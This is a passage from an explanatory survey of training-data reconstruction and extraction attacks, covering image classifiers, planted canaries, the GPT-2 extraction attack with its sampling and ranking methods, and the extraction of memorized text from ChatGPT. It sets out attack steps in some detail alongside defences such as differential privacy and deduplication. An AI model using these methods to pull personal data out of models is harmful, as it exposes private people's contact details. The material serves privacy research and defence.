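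Balle and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits and on the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10. The MNIST classifier had about 8,000 weights, and the attacker knew 10,000 of its training images. The CIFAR-10 classifier was a CNN with 55,000 weights, and the attacker knew 5,000 of its training images. In both cases, the attacker trained a shadow model for each of more than 50,000 auxiliary images. The CIFAR-10 reconstructor had 226 million weights, about 4,000 times as many as the classifier.

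### Replacing the weights with a few hundred queries

In the black-box version, the attacker sends the same 200 images of digits, or 500 CIFAR-10 images, to every shadow model and records the raw scores that the model computes before turning them into probabilities. With ten classes, this gives 2,000 or 5,000 scores per model, which replace the weights as the reconstructor's input. The attacker then sends the same images to the target.

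As a baseline, Balle and colleagues took the image closest to the missing one from those the attacker already had. A real attacker could not identify this image without the missing one, so a reconstruction that comes closer must contain information from the model. The table gives the average squared error per pixel over 1,000 missing images, each with its own target model.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
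|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Black-box attack | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Closest image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| White-box attack, starting weights unknown | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The paper describes the black-box results as "only marginally worse" than the white-box ones. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the black-box error is four times the white-box error. The black-box error is still about a third below the baseline, so the scores reveal something about the particular image.

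The attack needs very few queries because most of the attacker's work is training shadow models in private. GAMIN, by comparison, needs 320,000 queries for one digit. If a service returned full probabilities instead of raw scores, the attacker would learn almost as much, because the logarithms of the probabilities differ from the raw scores only by a constant. The paper reports no attack that uses rounded scores or labels.

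### Where the attack fails

A neural network starts training from random weights, and the attacker knew these weights in the main tests. When the attacker didn't know them, the error was about three times the baseline. Balle and colleagues then trained five million shadow models for MNIST, using 500 different sets of starting weights for each of 10,000 images, but the results did not improve. An attacker might know the starting weights if the developer published the random seed or started from a public model.

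The attack also failed on CIFAR-10 when the target used ReLU, a very common component that replaces negative values with zero. With ReLU, the missing image left more than 60% of the weights unchanged during training, so the weights as a whole held less information about it.

The CIFAR-10 classifiers were also poor, with an accuracy of about 40%. Balle and colleagues raised accuracy to 63% by using 50,000 known images and training for 2,000 passes through the data, but the reconstruction error rose to 0.0693, more than twice the baseline. These results are only weak evidence that the attack would work on a classifier good enough to deploy.

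Reconstruction did not require overfitting, however. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier was almost equally accurate on its training images and on new ones. An ordinary membership inference attack did barely better than chance, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the leak.

### How differential privacy limits reconstruction

Differential privacy is a property of the training algorithm, which must include some randomness. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible trained models,

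Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, replacing one record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A small δ allows for rare exceptions. The usual way to train neural networks with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every training step.

Balle and colleagues showed what this implies for reconstruction. Let κ be the best chance of guessing the missing example closely enough without seeing the model. If δ = 0, then for any attack

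chance of success ≤ κ × e^ε

To see why, suppose the developer had trained on some other record in place of the missing one. The attacker would learn nothing about the missing record from the model, so their chance would be at most κ. By the definition, putting the real record back can multiply that chance by at most e^ε.

If a blind guess would succeed one time in a million, an ε of 5 limits the attacker's success rate to about 0.015%, and an ε of 10 limits it to 2.2%. At an ε of 14 the limit exceeds 100%, so the formula gives no guarantee. Membership inference is much harder to prevent because the attacker starts with better odds. At an ε of 5, an attacker choosing between two equally likely records could be right up to 99.3% of the time. A developer who cares only about reconstruction can therefore add less noise, provided the attacker has little idea what the missing image is. If the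 attacker has narrowed it down to ten photographs, a blind guess already succeeds one time in ten (κ = 0.1), and an ε of 5 guarantees very little.

In experiments by Balle and colleagues, even a "large" ε stopped the attack with a "negligible" loss of accuracy. They describe this ε as much larger than the level needed against membership inference. When stronger privacy settings were used on digit images, the reconstructor produced realistic digits that were completely wrong. But this attack also fails when the starting weights are unknown, so the noise may have stopped a fragile method without removing all the information a better one could use.

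Hayes, Balle and Mahloujifar (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, derived a tighter limit for DP-SGD, and an attacker who also sees the gradients during training can nearly reach it. They found that two DP-SGD set-ups with the same ε can allow different rates of reconstruction, so a developer can't judge the risk from ε alone. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) shows how to calculate a minimum reconstruction error from the noise settings and a sample of similar data. A developer can also start from a target minimum error and calculate how much noise to add.

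### Comparing answers before and after an update

An attacker who doesn't have the rest of the training data can try to cancel out its effect. *Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) attacked classifiers that their owners keep training on new data. The attacker sends the same 100 images before and after an update and subtracts one set of scores from the other. With ten classes, this gives 1,000 numbers that mostly reflect the new examples.

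To interpret these numbers, the attacker trains a shadow model on their own data, makes 10,000 versions of it, each updated with different images, and trains a network to turn the differences in scores into images.

When the update was a single CIFAR-10 picture, the reconstruction's error was 0.014, while a random picture of the same class had an error of about 0.03. On MNIST, the random picture's error was only 22% higher than the attack's, because digits of the same class look alike. These errors can't be compared directly with those of Balle and colleagues. In their tests, the closest of 59,000 pictures had roughly the same error as a random CIFAR-10 picture of the right class has here, so the two papers probably scale pixels differently.

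When a model is updated with 100 images, the attack generates 20,000 candidates, sorts them into 100 groups and keeps one from each. On CIFAR-10, an average image of the right class had 60% more error than these reconstructions. On MNIST it had only 5.5% more, so the attack recovered little about the digits beyond the class average. The CIFAR-10 candidates had roughly the right shapes and background colours but were blurry.

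The attack takes only 200 queries, but the attacker has to make half before the update and half after it. Salem and colleagues tested updates of at most 100 examples, all new, and gave the attacker data from the same distribution as the target's. In a test on records of visits to places in New York, training the attack on Los Angeles data instead raised the error for a single record from 0.68 to 1.1, which was still better than picking a random record of the same class. Adding random noise to the scores had little effect on the 100-image attack. The researchers suggested differential privacy as a defence but did not test it.

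### Solving for the images from the weights

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, needed only the weights of one finished model. They attacked networks that sort images into two classes, such as animals and vehicles. Under certain conditions, if training continues long after such a network has learned to classify every training image correctly, its weights approach a solution, up to an overall scale, of

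θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label (1 or −1), Φ is the network's output and ∇Φ is its gradient with respect to the weights. λᵢ measures how much the image contributed to the weights. It is zero except for the images closest to the boundary between the classes, so the attack can recover only those. The attacker starts with random images and random values of λᵢ, then adjusts both until the sum matches the weights.

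There appear to be more than enough equations to recover a particular training image. The CIFAR-10 network had about 4.1 million weights, each giving one equation, while its 500 training images had only about 1.5 million pixel values.

The attack recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but clearly recognizable. However, Haim and colleagues ran it 100 times, producing 100,000 candidates, and picked out the best by comparing them with the real training images. An attacker would have to pick out the best ones without the originals. The networks were also small and fully connected. The researchers found CNNs harder to attack and left them for future work. Reconstruction also became harder as the training set grew.

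They could not fully explain why the search finds real images, since nothing guarantees that the equations have only one solution. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that without prior knowledge of the data, the equations have infinitely many solutions, some of which can be arbitrarily far from the real images.

For example, suppose a corner pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every training image. That pixel has no effect on the output of a two-layer network that satisfies the equation exactly. One could replace a training image with two copies, set the corner pixel to 50 in one and −50 in the other, and give each copy half of the original λ. The two changes cancel out, so the equation still holds. Any other number would also work.

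An attacker who knows that no pixel can be darker than black can reject this solution. Haim and colleagues used such knowledge when they penalized pixel values outside the normal range, so the proof doesn't contradict their results, but it does show that the equations alone are not enough. When Refael and colleagues shifted every pixel in the training images by 0.5 without telling the attacker, the reconstructions only vaguely resembled the originals, and with a shift of 5 the attack failed completely. They suggest a secret shift as a defence, but warn that an attacker might work out the shift from the model.

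Refael and colleagues argue that longer training makes the attack less reliable, because false solutions can lie further from the real images as the network gets closer to satisfying the equation. But Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions after longer training, perhaps because their limit on pixel values had already excluded many false solutions.

### Models trained on ten images

Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, also used a reconstructor network, but their attacker knows neither the other training images nor the starting weights. They attacked models made by transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network already trained on a large dataset, replaces its last layer, and trains only the new part on a small private set. The attacker needs the trained model's weights, the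 training procedure, the number of private images, and many similar images. Because only a small part of each model needs training, they could make 2.56 million shadow models.

Maciazek and Allison also corrected for lucky matches. Suppose an attack ignores the model and always returns the same typical face, which is close enough to 5% of all faces to count as a match. If the training set has 40 faces, this attack will match at least one of them 87% of the time. They therefore made the standard for a match strict enough that reconstructions would match an unrelated set of images only 1% of the time.

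By that standard, the attack succeeded 43% of the time on MNIST, 39% on CelebA faces and 22% on CIFAR-10 when the private set had ten images. With 40 images, the rate fell to between 4% and 5% on all three.

Differential privacy reduced accuracy much more here than in the tests by Balle and colleagues. With ten training images, Maciazek and Allison needed an ε of about 7 on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10 to reduce the success rate to 1.5%, and accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points. With 40 images, accuracy fell by just over 10 points. Each image in a small training set has a large influence on the model, so hiding one takes enough noise to obscure much of what the model learned from the others.

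### More precise images, stronger assumptions

| Attack | Access | What the attacker must know or have | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balle and colleagues, black-box | Raw scores | All other training images, the training procedure, the starting weights and auxiliary images | 200 or 500 |
| Updates-Leak | Scores before and after an update | Similar data and roughly when the update happens | 200 |
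| Haim and colleagues | Weights | The range of pixel values | None |
| Maciazek and Allison | Weights | The training procedure, the size of the training set and similar images | None |

All four attacks target particular training images, but none is black-box while making few assumptions. The two that work through queries require either nearly the whole training set or access at the right moment. Haim and colleagues assume the least about the data, but they need the weights of a network trained in a particular way.

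Balle and colleagues suggest their method as a test that developers could run before releasing a model, since a developer already has the training data and the starting weights. They don't expect criminals to use it.

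## Extracting training text from GPT-2

A language model outputs text, which is also what it was trained on, so it can reproduce a memorized passage word for word in ordinary use. An attacker can collect a large amount of output and work out which parts are copied from the training data. To recover a picture from an image classifier, an attacker has to work backwards from the scores or name it returns.

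The attack on GPT-2 also has all three properties: it is black-box, makes few assumptions and takes place after training. Its simplest form needs no auxiliary data, which was true of only GAMIN and a few other image attacks.

Some of the arguments about image attacks don't apply to text extraction. A copied passage is a particular training example rather than a class average. Hiding scores doesn't stop the model from producing text, which is what people use it for. The attacker also doesn't use an image generator that could have invented the details, though some passages may still be good guesses. However, an attacker who samples text can't choose whose data to recover, as an image attacker can by targeting employee 417.

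### Planting secrets in the training text

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, tested whether language models memorize text that doesn't help with their task. They added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. When they typed the sentence through the first few digits, the model completed the number.

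They called planted sentences like this canaries, and measured memorization by comparing a canary with all the sentences they could have planted instead. One canary was "The random number is 281265017", which is one of a billion possibilities. They gave each possibility a log-perplexity, −log₂ of the probability that the model assigned to it, so a lower number means a likelier sentence. The canary scored 14.63. The runner-up, which differed by one digit, scored 18.56, so the model considered the canary about 15 times as likely. They then calculated

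exposure = log₂(number of possible sentences) − log₂(rank of the canary)

First place among a billion gives an exposure of about 30, and 1,000th place gives about 20.

A secret with high exposure may not appear in ordinary use. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which still uses this measure, stresses that exposure is a rank, not a probability of recovery. In the example, the canary began with 2 but the most likely first digit was 0, so an attacker who always took the most likely digit would have missed it. Carlini and colleagues instead kept a list of partial numbers and always extended the most probable one, which found a canary after about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

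The method also worked on secrets that nobody had planted. It extracted three of ten credit card and social security numbers from models trained on the emails of individual employees at Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence, was much more resistant. Even a canary planted in its training data 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for extraction.

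Standard methods against overfitting did not reduce exposure, but training with differential privacy did. Even with ε set to a billion, which gives no meaningful guarantee in theory, exposure fell from 31 to about 3, while the model's loss on new text rose from 1.17 to 1.26.

In all these tests, the attacker knew what the secret looked like. AIhub's *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (2021) explains that naturally occurring text is harder to extract because the attacker doesn't know what to look for.

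### Generating 600,000 samples

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, 2020) tried to extract training text from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. The largest version has 1.5 billion weights. The model and the web pages were public, which limited the harm, but OpenAI had never released the dataset, so the researchers couldn't tailor the attack to it. GPT-2's loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text, and many people took such a small gap as a sign that a model had memorized very little.

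The researchers generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens in each of three ways:

1. Start from an empty prompt and pick each token at random from the 40 likeliest.
2. Start from an empty prompt, but flatten the probabilities for the first 20 tokens so that the openings vary more. The flattening has to wear off, or the model would soon stray from any memorized passage it had started.
3. Start with 5 to 10 tokens from other web pages, then continue as in the first method.

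The researchers added the second and third methods because the first kept producing the same popular texts. In an early trial, several hundred of the 200,000 samples were copies of one video streaming site's user guidelines.

### Ranking by confidence

To find the copies, the attack starts from the model's perplexity on each sample:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. Memorized text has low perplexity, but so does dull text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" over and over.

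The attack therefore compares GPT-2 with a reference that also handles dull text well but is unlikely to have memorized rare passages. One reference is the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights. Another is zlib, a common compression program that shrinks repetitive text to almost nothing. The scores are

small-model score = ln(perplexity of large GPT-2) / ln(perplexity of small GPT-2)

zlib score = ln(perplexity of large GPT-2) / compressed size in bits

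and the lowest scores are the most suspicious. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Sample | Perplexity, large GPT-2 | Perplexity, small GPT-2 | Compressed size | Small-model score | zlib score × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you", repeated | 1.2 | 1.25 | 240 bits | 0.82 | 7.6 |
| News story the model made up | 10 | 16 | 4,400 bits | 0.83 | 5.2 |
| A stranger's contact details | 2 | 40 | 4,800 bits | 0.19 | 1.4 |

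Ranking by perplexity alone would put the repeated phrase first, but both comparisons put the contact details first because only the large model predicts them well.

The researchers tried three more rankings. One used the medium-sized GPT-2 as the reference, and another compared each sample with the same text in lower case. The third took the lowest perplexity in any stretch of 50 tokens, to catch a short copy surrounded by new text.

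### What GPT-2 had memorized

The researchers combined three ways of sampling with six rankings, for 18 combinations. For each, they picked 100 samples from the top 1,000, leaving out near-duplicates, and searched the web for exact matches. OpenAI then checked all 1,800 samples against the training data. About a third, 604, were memorized.

| Ranking | Empty prompt | Flattened start | Web text as prompt |
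|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Best 50 tokens | 33 | 28 | 58 |

The zlib ranking had the highest hit rate, but it mostly found widely copied text such as licences and headlines. Only one of its finds was a random string, compared with 13 for the small GPT-2 ranking, so the small model is the better choice for an attacker looking for secrets.

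Of the 604 samples, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private people. Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020) shows a prompt of a few words producing a person's full name, phone number, email address and physical address. That person had posted the details online as the contact for a software project, but GPT-2 could output them in any context.

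GPT-2 also reproduced pages that had since disappeared from the web, and sometimes joined unrelated memorized fragments. In one sample, it described a real murder and named a victim of a later nightclub shooting as the killer.

The count of 604 is a minimum, since the researchers checked only 1,800 of 600,000 samples. Later work found that attacks of this kind recover far more training data than anyone had verified. Small changes to the prompt also affect how much text can be extracted. When GPT-2 always chose the most likely next token, it continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but continued "pi is 3.14159" with 799.

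### Model size and repetition

Several of the extracted strings each came from only one web page, but GPT-2 trained on them more than once. The least repeated example the researchers list, a random string of 87 characters, appeared ten times on its page. GPT-2 went through its training data about 12 times, so it trained on that string roughly 120 times.

To test the effect of repetition directly, Carlini and colleagues used a page that listed Reddit links, some of them many times. They gave three sizes of GPT-2 the start of a link and sampled 10,000 continuations from each. The largest model produced every link they tested that appeared at least 33 times, and none that appeared 17 times or fewer. The medium model produced about half as many, and the smallest produced none. All the links came from one page, so 33 is not a general threshold.

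*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) measured the effect of repetition across whole datasets. When a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it, on average, about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave models the beginnings of training passages and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. On a sample with many repeated passages, a model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of them. Better guessing alone doesn't explain this, because a 1.3-billion-weight model completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 of similar size trained on different data completed 6%. Longer prompts raised the largest model's rate from 33% with 50 tokens to 65% with 450,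 but an attacker who doesn't already have the document can't supply such a prompt.

### Which steps need token probabilities

An attacker needs only GPT-2's text output to collect samples, but all six rankings also require the probabilities that GPT-2 assigned to the tokens. The zlib score needs them because it divides GPT-2's perplexity by the compressed size of the text, although the attacker can do the compression locally. Unlike the others, the lower-case comparison also requires the service to score text that the model did not generate.

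A service that returns only text therefore prevents an attacker from ranking the candidates, but it can still output memorized text. The attacker could search the web for matches, as the researchers did, but only if the training data came from the web. If the data were private, the attacker would have no web pages to compare against and no help from the developer. They would have to rely on the ranking, and even with the best combination, a third of the candidates were not memorized.

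### Removing repeated text

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" suggests removing repeated text before training (deduplication). OpenAI had already removed duplicate pages from GPT-2's training data, but not passages repeated within a page or across pages.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. They built two tools. The first removes repeated passages of at least 50 tokens by alphabetically sorting the text that starts at each position in the dataset, which puts identical passages next to each other. The second removes whole documents that are almost identical, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates.

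With no prompt, copied passages made up 1.9% of the output of a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on the original data. The share was 0.14% for a model of the same size trained on data cleaned with the first tool, and 0.19% with the second. Neither tool made the models worse at predicting new text overall.

Kandpal and colleagues then ran the GPT-2 attack on two of these models, generating a million samples from each. The original model produced 1,427,212 different training passages of 400 characters, and the one trained without repeated passages produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. Deduplication weakened the zlib and lower-case rankings but hardly affected the comparison with a smaller model. Given one copied and one new sample, that comparison ranked the copy higher 87% of the time, compared with 88% without deduplication. The passages that the deduplicated model still reproduced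 may be unusual, because in a test on another model all three rankings were close to chance for passages that had appeared only once.

Deduplication also misses some copies. In the 2022 tests by Carlini and colleagues, it cut the share of passages a model reproduced from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages repeated fewer than 35 times in the original data. It made no difference for those repeated more than about 100 times, probably because slightly altered copies had survived. Lee and colleagues also warn that deduplication does not make passwords or medical records safe to train on.

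### Combining prompts, sizes and versions

These measurements mostly cover one attack on one model at a time. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) argues that a real attacker can try several prompts and several models trained on the same data. The study tested Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also released checkpoints (copies saved during training).

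Longer prompts, larger models and later checkpoints recovered more text overall, but each missed some passages that a weaker setup recovered. The total was up to twice as high when the researchers counted a passage as recovered if any combination worked. Combining checkpoints alone raised the total by more than half. For personal details such as names and phone numbers, the success rate rose from 22% with the best single model to 33% with several checkpoints.

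Deduplicating the training data lowered all these rates, but the combined attack on deduplicated models still recovered as much as the best single attack on ordinary ones. A developer who tests a deduplicated model with only one prompt and one checkpoint could therefore badly underestimate how much training data an attacker could extract.

Query limits would not prevent such an attack. More and colleagues note that in September 2024, a $5 account allowed 3,500 queries a minute to GPT-3.5. At that rate, collecting the 600,000 samples of the GPT-2 attack would take about three hours. A bigger problem is knowing which outputs are correct. The researchers prompted the models with real training text and compared the outputs with the originals. An attacker who tries many prompts and checkpoints would get many different continuations of the same text and would have to work out which, if any, was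 real.

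## Extracting training text from ChatGPT

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues carried out the first large extraction of training text from a deployed chatbot. They used a paid account, saw only the text the model produced, and knew neither the model's design nor its training data. They also wanted to know how much memorized text an attacker could extract from language models in general, which the GPT-2 attack had left open because people had to check its samples by hand.

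### Two ways to define memorized text

Nasr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memorization:

- A training passage is *extractably* memorized if someone without the training data can find a prompt that makes the model output it word for word.
- It is *discoverably* memorized if the model outputs it when prompted with the text that comes just before it in the training data.

Suppose a training document contains a plumber's address followed by a phone number. The number is discoverably memorized if the model produces it when a researcher who has the document types in the address. It is extractably memorized if the model produces it when someone without the document types in a few words from Wikipedia.

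Before 2023, researchers who prompted models with about 50 tokens of real training text found that many models had memorized roughly 1% of their training data. The attack on GPT-2 had verified memorization of only about 0.00001% of its training data, a hundred-thousandth of that share. Either real training text was a far better prompt than anything an attacker could come up with, or attacks were already producing much more training text than anyone had verified.

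Nasr and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 attack on open models whose training data is public, so that they could check every output. They found that verification was the main problem. They also compared the attack with prompting the model with real training text, using 16,647 training passages from GPT-Neo 6B, which has six billion weights. Prompting with real training text recovered 5,010 of the passages. The attack, which used no training data, recovered 1,799 of those 5,010, or 36%.

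The attack also recovered 618 passages that the test for discoverable memorization had missed. Nasr and colleagues suspect the test missed them because it looked only at the model's most likely continuation, while an attacker samples many. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024), a dissertation with a chapter on the study, calls discoverable memorization a "loose upper bound" on what an attacker could recover. The 618 passages show that it isn't strictly an upper bound, and for ChatGPT it was far too low.

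### Checking billions of tokens

Nasr and colleagues counted an output as training text only if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that matched the data exactly. They chose this length after comparing recent news articles with an older training set. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they set the minimum at twice that length. They also excluded repetitive matches, such as blank space and lists of numbers. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) describes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as still the standard minimum. Shorter matches may be common phrases, or the prompt may have revealed them.

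Searching terabytes of text from start to finish for every output would take far too long. The researchers used a suffix array, the kind of sorted index that Lee and colleagues had used to find repeated passages. It lists every ending of a text in alphabetical order. For "banana", the list is

a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

Any string inside the word is the beginning of one of these endings. To look for "nan", a program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it and repeats until it reaches "nana". For a text of nine trillion characters, this takes about 43 comparisons.

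When a model's training data was secret, Nasr and colleagues searched public web text instead. They merged four large collections that other developers had compiled for training language models and removed duplicate documents, which left nine terabytes of text. The index took up 45 terabytes, and building and searching it took three weeks on one large machine.

A 50-token match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it shows only that the passage was on the web, not that the developer trained on that particular page. A bigger problem is that the nine-terabyte dataset lacks some of the text that is online. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150 online, while the dataset contained only 70, partly because the manual search also accepted near-exact matches.

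The method also misses any private documents in the training data, since it can confirm only text that is already public.

### Larger models output more copies

Nasr and colleagues prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until they had a billion tokens of output. Between 0.03% and 1.4% of the tokens belonged to copied passages. The table shows how many different 50-token passages the smaller and larger models in six families produced.

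| Family | Smaller model | Passages | Larger model | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 1.3 billion weights | 39,000 | 6.7 billion | 109,000 |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 102,000 | 40 billion | 200,000 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 365,000 | 6 billion | 591,000 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 628,000 | 65 billion | 2,935,000 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 811,000 | 6.9 billion | 1,281,000 |
| RedPajama | 3 billion | 1,597,000 | 7 billion | 2,900,000 |

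These passages must overlap, since a copied stretch of 100 tokens contains 51 different passages of 50 tokens. GPT-Neo 6B's copied output was about 2.2 million tokens long, enough for at most 44,000 non-overlapping passages. That is still far more than anyone had verified before.

The larger model produced more passages in every family, but size explains little of the difference between families. The 7-billion-weight RedPajama model produced about 15 times as many passages as the 40-billion-weight Falcon. Some of that gap may come from the web text, which could contain more of one model's training data than another's. Length of training probably matters too. OPT's developers trained it for a relatively short time, while LLaMA's trained it for longer than usual to get better results from a smaller model. In a separate test, models trained more times on the same data reproduced a larger share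 of it.

Deduplication helped much less than it had in Kandpal and colleagues' tests. Two of the Pythia models also have versions trained on deduplicated data. Those versions produced a slightly larger number of distinct passages than the ordinary ones, and their estimated totals were at most 5% lower. Nasr and colleagues blame the deduplication method, which was too coarse to catch many repeated passages.

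### Estimating how much is left

A billion tokens of output contain only a fraction of the training text that a model can reproduce. When Nasr and colleagues generated about 500 times as much text from GPT-Neo 6B, they found more than 30 million different training passages, and new ones were still appearing. Early results can also give the wrong ranking of models. Pythia 1.4B produced new passages faster than GPT-Neo 6B at first, but it slowed down sooner and ended up with fewer.

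Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch and mark 100 fish, release them and later catch another 100. If 20 of the second catch are marked, the lake holds about 100 × 100 / 20 = 500 fish. This estimate assumes that all fish are equally easy to catch, but a model outputs some memorized passages far more often than others.

In a made-up example, a model has memorized 1,000 passages. Ten common ones make up 90% of its copied output, and the other 990 make up the rest. In a first batch of 100 copies, an attacker would typically see each common passage about nine times and ten rare passages once each, which makes 20 different passages. A second batch would also contain about 20, but only the ten common ones would be in both. The fish formula would then give an estimate of 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 passages, when the true number is 1,000.

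The Good-Turing method, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of passages that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next copy is new ≈ passages seen exactly once / all copies seen

For the first batch, this gives 10 / 100, or 10%. The true chance is 9.9%, because 980 of the 990 rare passages have not appeared yet. To look further ahead, Nasr and colleagues simulated the next copy using the estimated chances, updated the counts and repeated the process many times. They also smoothed the estimates for rare passages.

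The method predicts the next copy well but tends to underestimate the total. The first batch would look almost the same if the model had memorized 100,000 rare passages instead of 990, so a small sample can't show how many remain. From a billion tokens of GPT-Neo 6B's output, the method estimated a total of at least 3.6 million passages. The researchers later found 30 million, more than eight times as many.

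### Why ChatGPT looked private

During pre-training, a chatbot's underlying model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Further training, called alignment, relies partly on human ratings and teaches the model to answer as a helpful assistant and refuse certain requests. Nasr and colleagues attacked gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model that OpenAI offered to software developers.

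Chat training makes the GPT-2 attack harder to use on ChatGPT. The service places each message inside a conversation, so an attacker can't simply supply the start of a document for the model to continue. The model may also respond without continuing the text. When the researchers gave it the beginning of a passage about the BBC and asked it to continue, it responded with an apology that the information was incomplete, although they later showed that it had memorized the passage.

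When prompted with random Wikipedia snippets, ChatGPT produced 50 million tokens, of which only 0.02% belonged to copied passages. The rate was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a similar OpenAI model that wasn't built for conversation. LLaMA 65B's rate was about 40 times as high as ChatGPT's, but the smallest OPT model's was only 1.5 times as high. Nasr and colleagues say ChatGPT appears 50 times more private than any earlier model, which is roughly right for LLaMA 65B but not for the smallest OPT model.

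### What $200 of queries recovered

The researchers then found an unusual prompt that made ChatGPT drop its chat style and produce text resembling ordinary web pages. Much of it was nonsense, but about 3% was copied word for word from training data. That was 150 times the rate with ordinary prompts and about three times the rate of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The 3% is a share of the model's output, although Cooper reports it as the share of its training data that ChatGPT memorized.

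The researchers recovered more than 10,000 different training examples for $200. Several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000. The examples included paragraphs from novels, complete poems, computer code, the abstract of a scientific paper and an exact bitcoin address, which a model could not have produced by chance. The model output 93% of the examples only once, which suggests that many more had not yet been recovered.

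The researchers searched 15,000 outputs for personal details such as names, birthdays, phone numbers, postal and email addresses, and social media accounts, then checked whether each detail appeared in the web text. They found memorized personal details in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 86% contained real ones.

The researchers describe the details as belonging to "dozens of individuals", not thousands, so much of the 16.9% probably consisted of repeats, web links or the contact details of businesses. A revised version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), counted only phone numbers and email addresses and found them in 9.5% of outputs. It also puts the number of recovered examples at 27,171 for the same $200, apparently after a recount.

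Estimates of how much ChatGPT had memorized in total are much less certain. The Good-Turing method gave at least 1.5 million passages, but Nasr and colleagues warn against relying on this figure. The method needed 500 million copies from GPT-Neo 6B to become accurate, and they had less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT behaved like GPT-Neo 6B, they estimate that an attacker with more money could recover about a gigabyte of training text.

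An attacker would also need to tell copied text from invented text. The researchers tried the zlib ranking from the GPT-2 attack and report that it worked with "high precision", but only about 30% of the outputs it selected were on the web. The share was the same among all 494 outputs they checked by hand, so the ranking seems to have added little. It also requires token probabilities, which gpt-3.5-turbo did not provide, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers dealt with this.

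### Chat training hid the text without removing it

The clearest evidence comes from a test on the 1,000 longest examples the researchers had recovered. They removed the last 50 tokens from each example, gave ChatGPT the rest, and checked whether it could supply the ending.

| Model | Exact ending | Exact or nearly exact |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, trained for chat | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 75% | 84% |

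ChatGPT had already output all of these passages in full, so a test for discoverable memorization missed more than 90% of what the model was known to have memorized. The results for the other model suggest that both memorized the passages in pre-training, since OpenAI had probably trained them differently afterwards. Nasr and colleagues think the model forgot so little because pre-training usually lasts far longer than the later stages.

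A developer who tested only the finished chatbot could therefore conclude that it was safe when it was not. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, notes that about 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week, yet as far as the researchers knew, nobody had noticed the leak. Other people had seen the odd behaviour in August 2023 but had not realized that some of the text was training data. The researchers recommend testing the model both before and after chat training, but outsiders couldn't do this because OpenAI had not released the earlier version.

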